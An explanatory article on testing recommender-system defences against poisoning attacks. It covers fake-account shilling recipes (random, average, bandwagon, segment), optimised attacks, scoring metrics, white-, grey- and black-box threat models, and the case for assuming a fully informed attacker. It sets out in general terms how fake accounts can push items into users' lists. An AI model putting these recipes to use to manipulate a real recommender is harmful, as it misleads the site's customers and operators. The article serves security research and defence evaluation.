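# White-box and black-box testing of recommender robustness: why defences are tested against an attacker who knows everything

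## How recommenders are attacked and how defences are scored

A recommender system is software that chooses which few products, films, songs or news stories from a large catalogue to show each person. Most recommenders learn from data on what people bought, watched, clicked or rated. Anyone who can open an account can therefore supply some of that data, and sellers have a reason to supply false data. In 2002, Amazon looked into a complaint and found that users had manipulated its recommender into showing an unrelated book alongside a Christian classic (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*).

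Robustness is how little recommendations change when part of the data is false. Researchers test a defence by simulating an attack on it, which requires them to assume what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the recommender's data, algorithm and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows only what an outsider can observe, and grey-box attacks lie somewhere between. Researchers disagree about which assumption makes a test fair.

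### From a table to a list

A recommender learns from a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a rating or click recorded where a user has interacted with an item. Nearly all the cells are empty. Gowalla, a research dataset of location check-ins, has 29,858 users, 40,981 places and about a million recorded visits, so 99.92% of its cells are empty. The recommender has to estimate the missing values well enough to rank the items for each user.

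Matrix factorisation, which became widely known through a Netflix prediction contest, gives every user and every item an embedding, a short list of numbers. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain that each of a film's numbers may correspond to a recognisable quality, such as quirkiness or depth of character development, or to one that nobody could name. The matching number for a user measures how much that user likes films with that quality. To predict a user's score for a film, the method multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results.

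score(u, i) = p_u · q_i

Here p_u is the embedding of user u and q_i the embedding of item i. In an invented example, a user has the embedding (0.9, 0.1) and two films have (1.0, 0.5) and (0.2, 1.0). The first film scores 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 and the second scores 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28.

Training starts from random embeddings and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the sum of (r_ui − p_u · q_i)² over all the filled cells, where r_ui is the rating in the table. Most versions add a penalty that keeps the embedding values small. The model then scores every item the user has not yet tried and shows the K highest-scoring items, called the top-K list. Users are unlikely to see items far below it. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, examined 137,991 recommendation searches on the film site MovieLens and found that half of them ended within the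 first 40 titles.

Attackers can exploit the fact that training fits all the embeddings together. An item with five genuine ratings and fifty fake ones gets an embedding that mostly fits the fake ones. If the fake accounts also rate other items much as real people do, their embeddings end up near those of real users, and the item's score rises for real users too.

Older nearest-neighbour recommenders, which predict a person's ratings from those of the most similar users, have the same weakness. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Alice's closest match among seven genuine users rated a book 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker adds five accounts that imitate existing profiles and rate the book 1. One copies Alice's ratings exactly, so it becomes her nearest neighbour and the prediction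 changes from 0 to 1. Using the three nearest neighbours instead of one doesn't help, because two of the three are now fake.

### What attackers change, and to what end

Most robustness studies let the attacker add fake accounts to the training data, which is called poisoning. The attacker registers the accounts, has them rate or click on chosen items, and waits for the recommender to train on those ratings and clicks.

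Other attacks alter the items instead of the accounts, which works on recommenders that read descriptions or process pictures. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, describe attacks that add, delete or replace words in an item's text, and others that use image generators to produce a near-copy of the item's picture that the model ranks higher. Burke and colleagues had already compared falsified item content to the misleading keywords that web authors plant to fool search engines. An attack can also use both accounts and item content, as in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), which concerns machine-written reviews. *AlignPoison* (2026) targets a newer design, generative recommenders, which produce the identifiers of recommended items piece by piece, much as a language model produces text.

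Researchers also add small perturbations directly to the embeddings, which are numbers inside the model. They do this as a stress test and as a step in training, but no customer can do it to a recommender that a company trains on its own servers. The exception is federated recommenders, in which users' devices do part of the training and upload the results. An attacker who controls some of the devices can upload false results, which Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, call model poisoning.

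Attackers may want to promote an item (a "push" attack), demote one (a "nuke" attack), or degrade the whole service until people stop trusting it. Sellers can benefit from promotion and demotion, while degradation would mainly suit a rival platform. Degradation is also harder to hide. *Spattack* (2025) describes targeted attacks as stealthier and more harmful, since they can bias what people see without anyone noticing. Many experiments cover promotion only. Wang, Wu and colleagues defend that choice by pointing out that an attacker can demote an item by promoting others until it drops off the list.

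### The hand-made attacks

The early attacks followed simple rules, and researchers still use them as a baseline. Each fake account gives the target item the highest possible rating (or the lowest, to demote it) and rates other items, called filler, to look like a normal user. In the random attack, the filler ratings come from a bell curve around the average of all ratings on the site. In the average attack, each filler item gets ratings around its own average, which many sites publish. The bandwagon attack uses best-sellers as filler, so that each fake account has rated some of the same items as almost any real user. Later attacks compute the fake ratings by optimisation.

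These recipes were crude, but they worked. Lam and Riedl tried the random and average attacks in 2004 on about a million MovieLens ratings from 7,463 users, with 22 films as targets. Before the attack, a user's top 40 recommendations included 0.57 of the target films on average. When 100 fake accounts ran the average attack against a recommender that compares users with users, that number rose by 1,918%, to between 11 and 12. No attack in the study raised the recommender's overall prediction error by more than 0.023 points on the five-point scale, so an operator who watched only accuracy could easily have missed the attack.

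A recommender that compares items with items held up much better in the same tests, but some of that advantage came from the choice of attack. Burke and colleagues soon sketched a "consistency attack" for item-based recommenders, in which the fake accounts give similar ratings to the target and the victim's favourite items. In their small example, the attack raised the similarity between the target and the favourite book of a user called Alice from −0.78 to 0.77.

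### The families of defence

Detection tries to find fake accounts and remove them, or reduce their weight, before they do harm. Adversarial training exposes the model to deliberately harmful changes so that it learns to withstand them. Other robust training methods also make the model harder to mislead. Wang, Wu and colleagues, for instance, train three models side by side, and when any two agree on a missing rating, they supply it to the third. Certified robustness, the subject of *PORE* (2023), guarantees mathematically that no attack within a stated capability, such as a maximum number of fake accounts, can do more than a stated amount of damage.

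Adversarial training needs a closer look, because the harmful changes in it are often changes to the model's own numbers. The usual version minimises

L(Θ) + λ L(Θ + Δ)

where Θ stands for all the embeddings, L is the ordinary training error, λ is a weight, and Δ is the perturbation, up to a fixed size, that raises the error most. Fake accounts do not act on a model in this way, and it is an open question how far protection against Δ protects against them. Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, doubted that it did and trained on fake users instead.

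Later results are mixed. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, tested the standard method with matrix factorisation on Gowalla. The method cut the share of users shown a target item from 0.201% to 0.034% under one optimised attack. Under the simple random attack, the share rose from 0.148% to 0.201%, though results varied enough between runs that the increase may be noise. Their variant gives larger perturbations to users whom the model already fits closely, because attacks reached those users more often, and it lowered the share under both attacks.

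How well a defence works also depends on the type of recommender. *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023), a survey since extended to work from 2025, compared defences under a bandwagon attack on news data. The standard defence roughly halved the attack's effect on matrix factorisation but did not protect a model that predicts the next item from the order of earlier ones, for which detection worked better.

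### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is the tester's description of the attacker, which Wang, Wu and colleagues divide into goal, knowledge and capability. The goal is promotion, demotion or degradation, and the tester names the target items. Knowledge covers the data, the algorithm and the parameters. Capability is what the attacker can change, which for poisoning is usually limited by caps on the number of fake accounts and the number of items each account may rate.

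In an invented example, a publisher wants one novel to appear in as many top-20 lists as possible. It can see every book's average rating but does not know the algorithm, and it can run 100 accounts that rate at most 30 books each.

There is good reason to separate an attacker's knowledge from its capability, though some authors, including Wang, Yu and colleagues, count knowledge as part of capability. Capability determines which attacks are possible, while knowledge affects which of them the attacker picks. If the publisher in the example learned the algorithm, it would still have 100 accounts and 3,000 ratings, but it could choose the ratings better. To measure how much knowledge helps an attacker, a tester has to keep capability fixed. If a study gives its white-box attacker more accounts than its black-box attacker, the effect of knowledge can't be separated from the effect of the extra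 accounts.

Calling a recommender robust means little without a threat model that specifies, in the words of Burke and colleagues, "against what attacks, on what scale, and with what system knowledge".

### Scoring an attack and a defence

HR@K, the hit ratio, is the share of users whose top K recommendations contain a given item. An HR@20 of 0.05 means that one user in twenty has the item in their top twenty. Papers use HR@K to measure both recommendation accuracy and the success of promotion attacks. For accuracy, the item is one that the user chose and the researchers held back from training, so a high value is good. For a promotion attack, the item is the attacker's target, so the defender wants a low value.

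The hit ratio is the same whether an item is first or last in the list. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG@K) gives more credit for higher positions. For a single item of interest at position r, it equals 1 / log₂(r + 1), or 0 if the item misses the list. The score is therefore 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 1/3 for seventh. For several items of interest, nDCG@K is the sum of their credits divided by the largest sum any ordering could give.

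Together, the two measures show roughly how high an attack's targets rank in the lists they reach. In one of the 2024 tests by Zhang and colleagues, an attack got its targets into the top 50 of 1.761% of users, with an nDCG of 0.402%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 0.23 per hit, which is the credit nDCG gives an item at around position 20. At that position, most people would have had to scroll to see the promoted item.

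To score a defence, researchers compare three hit ratios for the target: before the attack, after the attack with no defence, and after the attack with the defence in place. Robustness improvement, which Wang, Wu and colleagues credit to the 2021 work on training with fake users, combines them:

RI = 1 − (HR_defended − HR_clean) / (HR_attacked − HR_clean)

The fraction is the part of the damage that gets past the defence. Suppose a target has a hit ratio of 0.05 on clean data, 0.45 after an attack and 0.15 after the same attack on the defended recommender. The attack adds 0.40 without the defence and 0.10 with it. A quarter of the damage remains, so RI = 1 − 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.75. An RI of 1 means the defence prevented all the damage, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative value means it increased the damage. The formula also works for demotion, because both differences are negative and the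 signs cancel.

The denominator is worth checking when comparing papers, because the survey by Zhang and colleagues gives it as HR_attacked − HR_defended, apparently by mistake. That version would turn the 0.75 above into 0.67 and would mean dividing by zero for a defence that had no effect.

RI does not measure how a defence affects the accuracy of recommendations, so studies report accuracy next to it. A recommender that showed everyone the same fixed list would be immune to fake accounts but of little use. In the 2024 tests, a defence that filters out user–item pairs with poorly matching embeddings lowered HR@20 on clean Gowalla data from 11.35% to 10.48%, while the variant of adversarial training raised it to 13.42%.

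An RI also applies only to the defence and attack that were tested. Zhang and colleagues ran the same filter against two attacks on a graph-based recommender trained on Yelp data, using target items that were recommended to nobody before the attack. Against the random attack, the filter cut the targets' hit ratio from 0.381% to 0.058%, an RI of 0.85. Against an optimised attack with the same number of fake accounts, the hit ratio was 1.761% without the filter and 5.965% with it, an RI of about −2.4.

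## What an attacker can know about a recommender

The publisher in the invented example sees every book's average rating but does not know the algorithm. Its attack would be black-box under most papers' definitions and white-box under at least one. The definitions can differ because "knowledge" covers at least six things here, and an attacker may have any of them without the rest.

### Six kinds of knowledge

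An attacker may have all of the interaction data (the table of ratings or clicks), a sample of it, or only a few summary figures. Knowing the algorithm means knowing the type of recommender, how it trains and, ideally, the settings that engineers choose by hand, such as the length of the embeddings. The attacker may also know the trained parameters, which are chiefly the embeddings. Anyone with an account can collect the site's recommendations and see how they change when the account behaves differently. Shops publish much of their item content, which includes descriptions, pictures and categories. The attacker may also know something about the defence, such as how a filter detects suspicious accounts.

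Lam and Riedl listed much of this in 2004. They wrote that an attack might require knowledge of the items, users, ratings and algorithm, and that knowing the algorithm's parameters could help an attacker tune the attack. They also counted the work of finding these things out as part of the effort an attack takes.

An attacker can sometimes work out one kind of knowledge from another. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier work in which outsiders tracked a site's public recommendations over time and inferred which items a particular person had rated. Someone with all the data and the exact algorithm can also train a copy that recommends much the same things as the original, without breaking into the system.

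### High-knowledge and low-knowledge attacks

In the 2000s, researchers ranked attacks by how much the attacker had to know, mostly about the data. Burke and colleagues used the term "perfect knowledge attack" for one whose fake profiles match the site's real ones exactly, except for the target's rating. That definition doesn't require knowledge of the model. Burke and colleagues doubted that a real attacker could copy the data so accurately.

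Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, distinguished the effort of gathering knowledge for an attack from the effort of carrying it out. The random attack needs only two figures for the whole site, while the average attack needs one for every filler item. They judged that the bandwagon attack also needs little knowledge, because anyone can look up best-sellers elsewhere. The consistency attack, which they renamed the favourite-item attack, needs far more because the attacker must know what an individual user likes. They thought it impractical but useful as an upper bound on attacks that exploit users' tastes.

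A successful attack may need very little of this knowledge. O'Mahony and colleagues (2005) found in *Recommender Systems* that attacks could work when the attacker had few statistics about the ratings. Mobasher and colleagues proposed the segment attack, which only requires knowing a handful of items that some group of customers likes. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues (2006) tested it in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, using five horror films, including *Psycho* and *Jaws*, from public lists of favourites. The fake accounts gave top ratings to the horror films and the target, and the lowest rating to their filler items. In a dataset with 943 real users, about ten fake accounts raised the target's predicted rating among fans of those films by 0.6 points on a five-point scale. The recommender was item-based, a type that had largely withstood the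 average attack, which requires more knowledge of the ratings.

The segment attack is "low-knowledge" only with respect to data. Mobasher and colleagues designed it with item-based recommenders in mind, and low ratings for the filler items work well because of how those recommenders calculate similarity. Later work tends to merge knowledge of the data with knowledge of the algorithm. *Empowering shilling attacks with Katz and Exclusivity-based relatedness*, for example, contrasts low-knowledge attackers with "informed" ones, who know both the model and the distribution of the data. An attacker who knows the algorithm but has hardly any data fits neither description.

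### One label, several attackers

The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box ought to have cleared this up, but researchers define them differently.

Fang and colleagues define them by knowledge of the algorithm and its parameters. Their victim is a graph-based recommender, which treats users and items as points and ratings as links between them. To make recommendations for a user, it simulates a walk that starts at that user and follows links at random, preferring those with higher ratings. At each step the walk returns to the start with probability α, called the restart probability. The recommender then suggests the unrated items on which the walk spends most time. The shares of time, p_u, satisfy

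p_u = (1 − α) Q p_u + α e_u

where Q contains the probabilities of moving along each link and e_u marks the starting user. Since Q comes directly from the ratings, α is the only other number needed. The white-box attacker knows the ratings, the algorithm and α. The grey-box attacker lacks α, and the black-box attacker does not know the algorithm either. In the black-box test, the researchers planned the attack on a graph-based recommender and used it against matrix factorisation, where it still had some effect.

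"Parameters unknown" is therefore a small handicap in this study, because the attacker lacks only one number between 0 and 1. The handicap would be much larger with matrix factorisation, because a model of the Gowalla data with embeddings of 64 numbers would have about 4.5 million parameters.

*RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023), a software library for comparing attacks and defences, defines the types of attacker differently. Its white-box attacker has all the training data and knows the model's structure and parameters. The grey-box attacker has part of the data and knows nothing about the model, while the black-box attacker has only the feedback that "spy" accounts receive. Fang and colleagues' black-box attacker, who has every rating, therefore knows more than the grey-box attacker in *RecAD*.

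Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, call an experiment "white-box" when the victim model is identical to the surrogate model that the attacker uses to plan the attack. The attacker isn't given the victim's parameters, but obtains an equivalent model by training the same kind of model on the same data. Tang and colleagues complain that all the earlier optimised attacks they reviewed were tested only in this way, and they warn that the results may not carry over to a different victim model.

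The table sets these attackers side by side. A dash marks knowledge that the definition leaves out.

| Attacker | Interaction data | Algorithm | Trained parameters | Returned recommendations | Item content | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attack (Lam and Riedl) | Overall mean and spread | – | – | – | – | – |
| Average attack (Lam and Riedl) | Mean for each item | – | – | – | – | – |
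| Perfect knowledge (Burke and colleagues) | Full profiles | – | – | – | – | – |
| Segment attack (Mobasher and colleagues) | Items that a group likes | Designed for item-based | – | – | Categories, such as genre | – |
| White-box (Fang and colleagues) | All | Yes | Yes (α) | – | – | – |
| Grey-box (Fang and colleagues) | All | Yes | No | – | – | – |
| Black-box (Fang and colleagues) | All | No | No | – | – | – |
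| White-box (*RecAD*) | All | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Grey-box (*RecAD*) | Part | No | No | – | – | – |
| Black-box (*RecAD*) | None | No | No | Yes | – | – |
| White-box (Tang and colleagues) | All | Yes | Equivalent, by training a copy | – | – | – |

The last column is empty, so even a "white-box" attacker in these papers need not know about the defence. Fang and colleagues, for instance, tested an attack that took no account of the detector, which still missed between 20% and 50% of fake users.

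The same confusion appears in surveys. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses Fang and colleagues' definition of grey-box, in which the attacker knows the algorithm but not its parameters. But it describes its example, TrialAttack, mainly by the attacker's partial data, which is scraped from the web and used to train a local simulator. It describes two other attacks, LOKI and PoisonRec, as black-box, but its summary table lists both as using the victim's data, which a black-box attacker would not have under the definition in *RecAD*.

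The labels can also mislead within a single study. Wang, Ye and colleagues label the random and average attacks "white box", although neither uses the model at all. In their experiments, the label seems to mean access to the full dataset. On film ratings from MovieLens, the target items had an HR@50 of 2.97% before any attack. The random attack lowered it to 2.28% and the average attack to 1.67%, whereas AIA, a grey-box attack that uses a surrogate model and 20% of the data, raised it to 4.59%. AIA probably did better because it makes good use of a fifth of the data, while the random attack ignores nearly everything its attacker is allowed to see. Taken literally, the labels would suggest instead that attackers do better with less knowledge. The study also labels another attack, WGAN, white-box in the table of attack results and grey-box in the table of defences.

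The experiments by Fang and colleagues are more informative about how much knowledge helps an attacker, because every attack used the same number of fake accounts and filler items. With fake accounts equal to 3% of real users, the random attack gave randomly chosen films a hit ratio (HR@10) of 0.38% on a small MovieLens dataset, and the white-box attack 1.34%. On Amazon video ratings, the figures were 14.56% and 18.28%. Knowing the full ratings and the algorithm therefore multiplied the hit ratio by 3.5 on MovieLens and by less than 1.3 on Amazon. Fang and colleagues suspect that the video data were easier to attack because they were sparser, so fake users could more easily resemble many real ones. If so, crude attacks may already achieve most of the effect of a white-box attack on some sites.

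### Public ratings without the model, and code without the weights

Papers differ in how they classify an attacker who has collected every public rating on a site but knows nothing about its model. Tang and colleagues treat this as the ordinary case, since they assume that the attacker has some or all of the training data and that any knowledge of the model is optional. Fang and colleagues would call the attacker black-box. *RecAD* has no definition that fits, because its grey-box attacker has only part of the data and its white-box attacker also knows the model.

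It is also doubtful that "every public rating" includes all the data. Williams and colleagues thought it unlikely, if not unrealistic, that an attacker would know all of a real system's ratings, whereas Fang and colleagues wrote that the ratings are usually public. Tang and colleagues agree with Fang and colleagues, citing Amazon reviews, Twitter follows and Quora upvotes, but they also observe that real recommenders rely far more on implicit signals, such as purchases and viewing, than on explicit ratings. A review page does not list the people who bought the product without reviewing it. An attacker who has copied all the reviews may therefore have only a fraction of the training data, and a study that calls this "full data" should say which data it means.

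Suppose a company publishes its recommender's code but not its trained parameters, often called weights. Fang and colleagues would call an attack grey-box if the attacker also has the ratings. This attacker again falls between the definitions in *RecAD*, where a grey-box attacker knows nothing about the model. An attacker who also has the training data and settings can train a copy of the recommender and so gain what Tang and colleagues call white-box knowledge. An attacker with only the code knows how the recommender would respond to a given table of ratings but does not have the table.

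An attacker who doesn't know all of a recommender's settings need not be seriously hindered. The attack by Fang and colleagues still raised hit ratios substantially when the attacker did not know the setting α.

### Why poisoning differs from an attack on a fixed model

Knowing a model's parameters helps an attacker most when the model will not change before the attack takes effect. For example, someone who wants to fool a finished image classifier can use its parameters to calculate how each change to a picture will alter the output.

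Fang and colleagues describe "profile pollution", an attack on recommenders in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to a site where the visitor has an account. The requests add false entries to a real person's history, and the existing model responds to them. Earlier researchers showed that YouTube, Amazon and Google search were vulnerable, though the method is hard to use on a large scale.

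Poisoning works through training, so the model that the attacker wants to influence does not yet exist when the fake accounts go in. Tang and colleagues write the attacker's problem as one optimisation inside another:

choose F to minimise L_adv(Θ\*), where Θ\* minimises L(D, Θ) + L(F, Θ)

D is the genuine data, F the fake data, L the ordinary training error and Θ the model's parameters. L_adv is low when real users' scores for the target are high compared with their scores for other items. The relevant parameters are Θ\*, which result from training on genuine and fake data together.

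A recommender's current parameters may not be enough to predict the effect of an attack. In an invented example, two sites represent each book by a single number, the average of its ratings. The target book's number is 2 on both sites, but it has 5 genuine ratings on one and 500 on the other. An attacker adds 15 ratings of 5 on each site. After retraining, the number is 85 / 20 = 4.25 on the first site and 1,075 / 515 ≈ 2.09 on the second. An attacker who had stolen only the parameters could not have predicted this difference, because the book's number was the same on both sites, but one who knew the ratings and the training rule could have predicted both results without seeing the parameters.

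The same point holds for the methods that attackers use to improve fake ratings step by step. They need to know how a small change in F would change L_adv:

dL_adv/dF = ∂L_adv/∂F + (∂L_adv/∂Θ\*) · (dΘ\*/dF)

The product at the end is the effect that passes through retraining. In matrix factorisation, it is the whole effect, because fake ratings don't appear in a real user's score, p_u · q_i, and can change it only by changing the embeddings. An attacker who held the embeddings fixed would calculate that fake ratings have no effect. According to Tang and colleagues, all four earlier studies they examined left this product out, which made those studies' attacks weaker than they could have been.

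Tang and colleagues train the surrogate model on the genuine and fake data, measure how well the target does, adjust the fake ratings, and repeat. This requires data and a training procedure, but not the victim's current parameters.

Daily retraining makes those parameters even less useful. Suppose an attacker obtains Monday's embeddings and the site retrains the model from scratch on Tuesday. Because training starts from random numbers, Tuesday's embeddings may look quite different even if the recommendations barely change. For instance, rotating all the embeddings together changes every number in them without changing any score. The stolen embeddings would still show which users and items the model treated as similar on Monday, and much of that would probably still hold on Tuesday. But an attacker who already had the ratings and the training procedure could work out most of it without them.

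Knowing the model's current parameters should be more useful to an attacker who has only part of the data, because the parameters summarise ratings the attacker cannot see. It should also be more useful if the site updates its existing model with new clicks instead of retraining from scratch, because the current embeddings are then the starting point for the next model. A threat model for poisoning therefore needs to specify how and when the victim retrains, as well as whether the attacker knows its parameters.

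## The argument for assuming full knowledge

Few people who attack a real recommender will have its code, its settings and every rating in its database. Researchers nevertheless have an argument for testing defences against an attacker who has them all:

1. A defender cannot reliably know what attackers know.
2. Secrets about a system leak through insiders, publications and inference, and nobody can make them secret again.
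3. A defence that holds against an informed attacker also holds against a less informed one with the same capability.
4. Underestimating an attacker costs more than overestimating one.

Therefore, testers should assume full knowledge. The argument comes from cryptography, where it is stronger than it is for recommenders.

### From ciphers to recommenders

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The telegraph had led armies to send far more messages, and a cipher that relied on a large secret codebook was useless once the enemy captured the book. One rule, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, says that a cipher's design must not need to be secret, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another says that correspondents must be able to change the key, a short secret setting, whenever they like. An army that loses its cipher machine can then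 restore secrecy by changing the key.

The mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), stated the principle as an explicit assumption that the enemy knows the system. By "system" he meant a family of ways to scramble a message, from which the key selects one. The enemy knows the family and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often know less, and he gave two answers. If the enemy can't tell which of three types of cipher the sender is using, the choice of type can count as part of the key. He also called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since the enemy will probably find out the system eventually.

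The assumption that an attacker knows everything can be defended as pessimistic or as realistic. A pessimistic assumption gives an upper limit on the damage, which is useful even if no attacker ever knows that much. Calling the assumption realistic means predicting that some attacker will have full knowledge.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) assumed that the attacker knew all the data used to train a classifier. They called this "generally, an unrealistic assumption" but kept it to analyse the worst case, and noted that a real attacker could use similar data instead.

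In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) applied Kerckhoffs's principle to recommenders. They warned that attackers could easily learn a recommender's algorithm or even its settings, for instance through insiders, and that a defender who underestimated them could suffer substantial loss. They granted that complete knowledge "seems extreme" but thought that assuming it allowed a robust assessment of what highly motivated attackers could do. Their remark about insiders covers only the algorithm and its settings, but their attack also takes the whole table of ratings as input. To justify assuming that the attacker knows the ratings, they relied on the general appeal to the worst case.

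The later paper *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) concentrates on white-box attacks to find the theoretical upper bound of the damage, without making a forecast. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box evaluation has become the most common kind in research on adversarial robustness, partly because researchers publish the code of new defences and models. Convenience probably plays a part too, since a researcher who already has the code needs no extra access to run a white-box attack.

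### What defenders can know about attackers

A defender's uncertainty about what attackers know doesn't imply that attackers know everything. Wang, Yu and colleagues describe the typical attacker as facing a complex black box, with little view of the training data or the algorithm. An operator also knows which employees can read its database and what earlier attackers did, so it could assign probabilities to several kinds of attacker and prepare for each accordingly. Shannon himself assigned probabilities when the type of cipher was uncertain.

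Operators learn mainly from the attacks they catch, and the best-informed attackers may be the hardest to catch. Operators can also misjudge what an attack could do. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes a detector for malicious PDF files that two researchers tested in 2013. The most aggressive attack they could conceive got only 0.025% of the malicious files past one version of the detector. They suspected that this version was robust because its calculations were hard to reverse. Biggio and colleagues then designed an attack that used the gradient, which shows how to change an input to alter the classifier's output fastest. The detector's designers later used that attack to show that such detectors were vulnerable.

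It isn't safe to assume that an attacker knows nothing, either. Biggio and Roli observe that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows what a system is for, and so roughly what kind of data it was trained on. A bookseller's recommender, for example, must have learned from people's interactions with books.

These are good reasons to include a fully informed attacker in testing, but they don't make tests with less informed attackers worthless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training algorithm. The defender may keep the trained parameters and the training data secret. For a recommender, that attacker would know the algorithm and see recommendations but might have few of the ratings.

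### Leaks and stale secrets

A recommender's design is hard to keep secret because employees change jobs, companies publish papers about their systems, and outsiders can work out some of the rest. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) concludes that a secret design adds little security to machine learning in general. A black-box model may later become a white box, and anyone who can see its predictions can train a substitute and use it to plan attacks.

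However, some of a recommender's secrets go out of date. A site that retrains every night replaces its embeddings each time, much as an army changes its cipher key.

A poisoning attacker has more use for the ratings and the training procedure than for the embeddings, and they change much more slowly. A company may need months to change its algorithm, and it can't change what its customers bought last year. It also can't undo the publication of data. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" And What They Mean for Transparent AI* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes several datasets, including Netflix's viewing histories, that their owners published as anonymous and researchers later linked to real people.

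However, a leak only helps the attackers it reaches. A rival that hires away an engineer may learn a great deal about a recommender, but a seller who has just bought fifty fake accounts learns nothing from that hire. Unless the secret becomes public, a leak makes full knowledge plausible for Li and colleagues' highly motivated attacker, but not for the ordinary cheat.

### When a strong defence covers weaker attackers

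An informed attacker can ignore what it knows and act as an uninformed one would. A defence that limits the damage from every informed attack therefore also limits the damage from every uninformed attack with the same capability. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) draws this conclusion in its advice on testing defences, and adds that a defence that limits the damage from uninformed attacks may not limit the damage from informed ones.

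In practice, testers can run only the informed attacks they have managed to design, and some of those are poor. In the *RecAD* experiments, a grey-box attack beat two simple ones labelled white-box. A defence could therefore withstand a poor white-box attack but fail against a good black-box one. Testers can address this by also running the methods of less informed attackers and judging the defence by the greatest damage any attack does.

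The condition about equal capability is harder to satisfy, because real attackers have budgets. Wang, Yu and colleagues list knowledge, cost and the need to stay hidden as constraints on an attack, and an attacker can save on one and spend more on another. In an invented example, one publisher pays an insider for the ratings and has money left for 100 fake accounts, while a second spends everything on 500 accounts. A defence that withstands the first publisher could still fail against the second. The tester can address this by trying several numbers of accounts, including more than an informed attacker could probably afford.

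### The cost of guessing wrong

A defender who underestimates attackers may end up recommending products that only fake accounts like, and may lose customers' trust. A defender who overestimates them may give real users worse recommendations every day, even if no one ever attacks, and engineers may spend months on an unlikely attacker instead of blocking common ones.

Defences can noticeably reduce accuracy. In the Gowalla tests by Zhang and colleagues, the filter led to about 8% fewer hits on clean data, although their version of adversarial training led to more hits. Biggio and Roli describe a similar loss in image recognition. A classifier that rejects inputs too far from its training examples will stop some attacks, but the stricter the rule, the more legitimate inputs it gets wrong.

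Overestimating the enemy makes more sense for ciphers than for recommenders, because a message can't be made secret again once an enemy has read it. A recommender's operator can delete fake accounts and retrain the model, which ends the promotion but doesn't refund customers who already bought the promoted product. Biggio and Roli accept that reacting to attacks can sometimes be more convenient and effective than only preparing for future ones, and they recommend fast detection, frequent retraining and checks on the system's decisions. In 2005, for example, spammers began putting their text inside images to get past filters. Defenders responded with tools that recognised known images or read the text in them, and later with classifiers trained on visual features. The volume of image spam eventually fell.

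Whether underestimating an attacker is worse than overestimating one depends on how likely a well-informed attack is, how much harm it does before the operator notices, and how much the defence reduces accuracy for everyone else. If an attack is rare and easy to reverse, a permanent loss of accuracy could well be worse.

This objection is weaker than it may seem, because the conclusion is only about testing. A researcher can run a white-box attack on a copy of the system without harming customers. Recommendations may become less accurate if the operator then installs a defence, but the operator can look at the worst-case result and decide that the defence isn't worth the lost accuracy.

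However, researchers who ranked defences only by their white-box results might discard a cheap method that stops most real attackers because a fully informed one could get round it. Carlini and colleagues write that the purpose of a test should determine its method. In their example, a test of a spam detector whose attackers have no direct access to the model would look very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision system.

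### What would be the key?

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A white-box test gives the attacker full knowledge of the system, so the principle can justify such a test only if a recommender has nothing that should count as a key.

Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. Random numbers that a model draws afresh for each prediction meet both conditions, but a single random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

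The choice of algorithm and settings makes a poor key because there are too few plausible choices. Suppose an attacker considers eight algorithms and four embedding lengths. The attacker could plan an attack on each of the 32 combinations. A simple cipher that swaps letters of the alphabet has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of intercepted English would in principle be enough to determine the message. A wrong guess about the settings also may not matter much. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020), the attacker knew that the victim used matrix factorisation but not that its embeddings had 64 numbers. Attacks that assumed other lengths did about as well.

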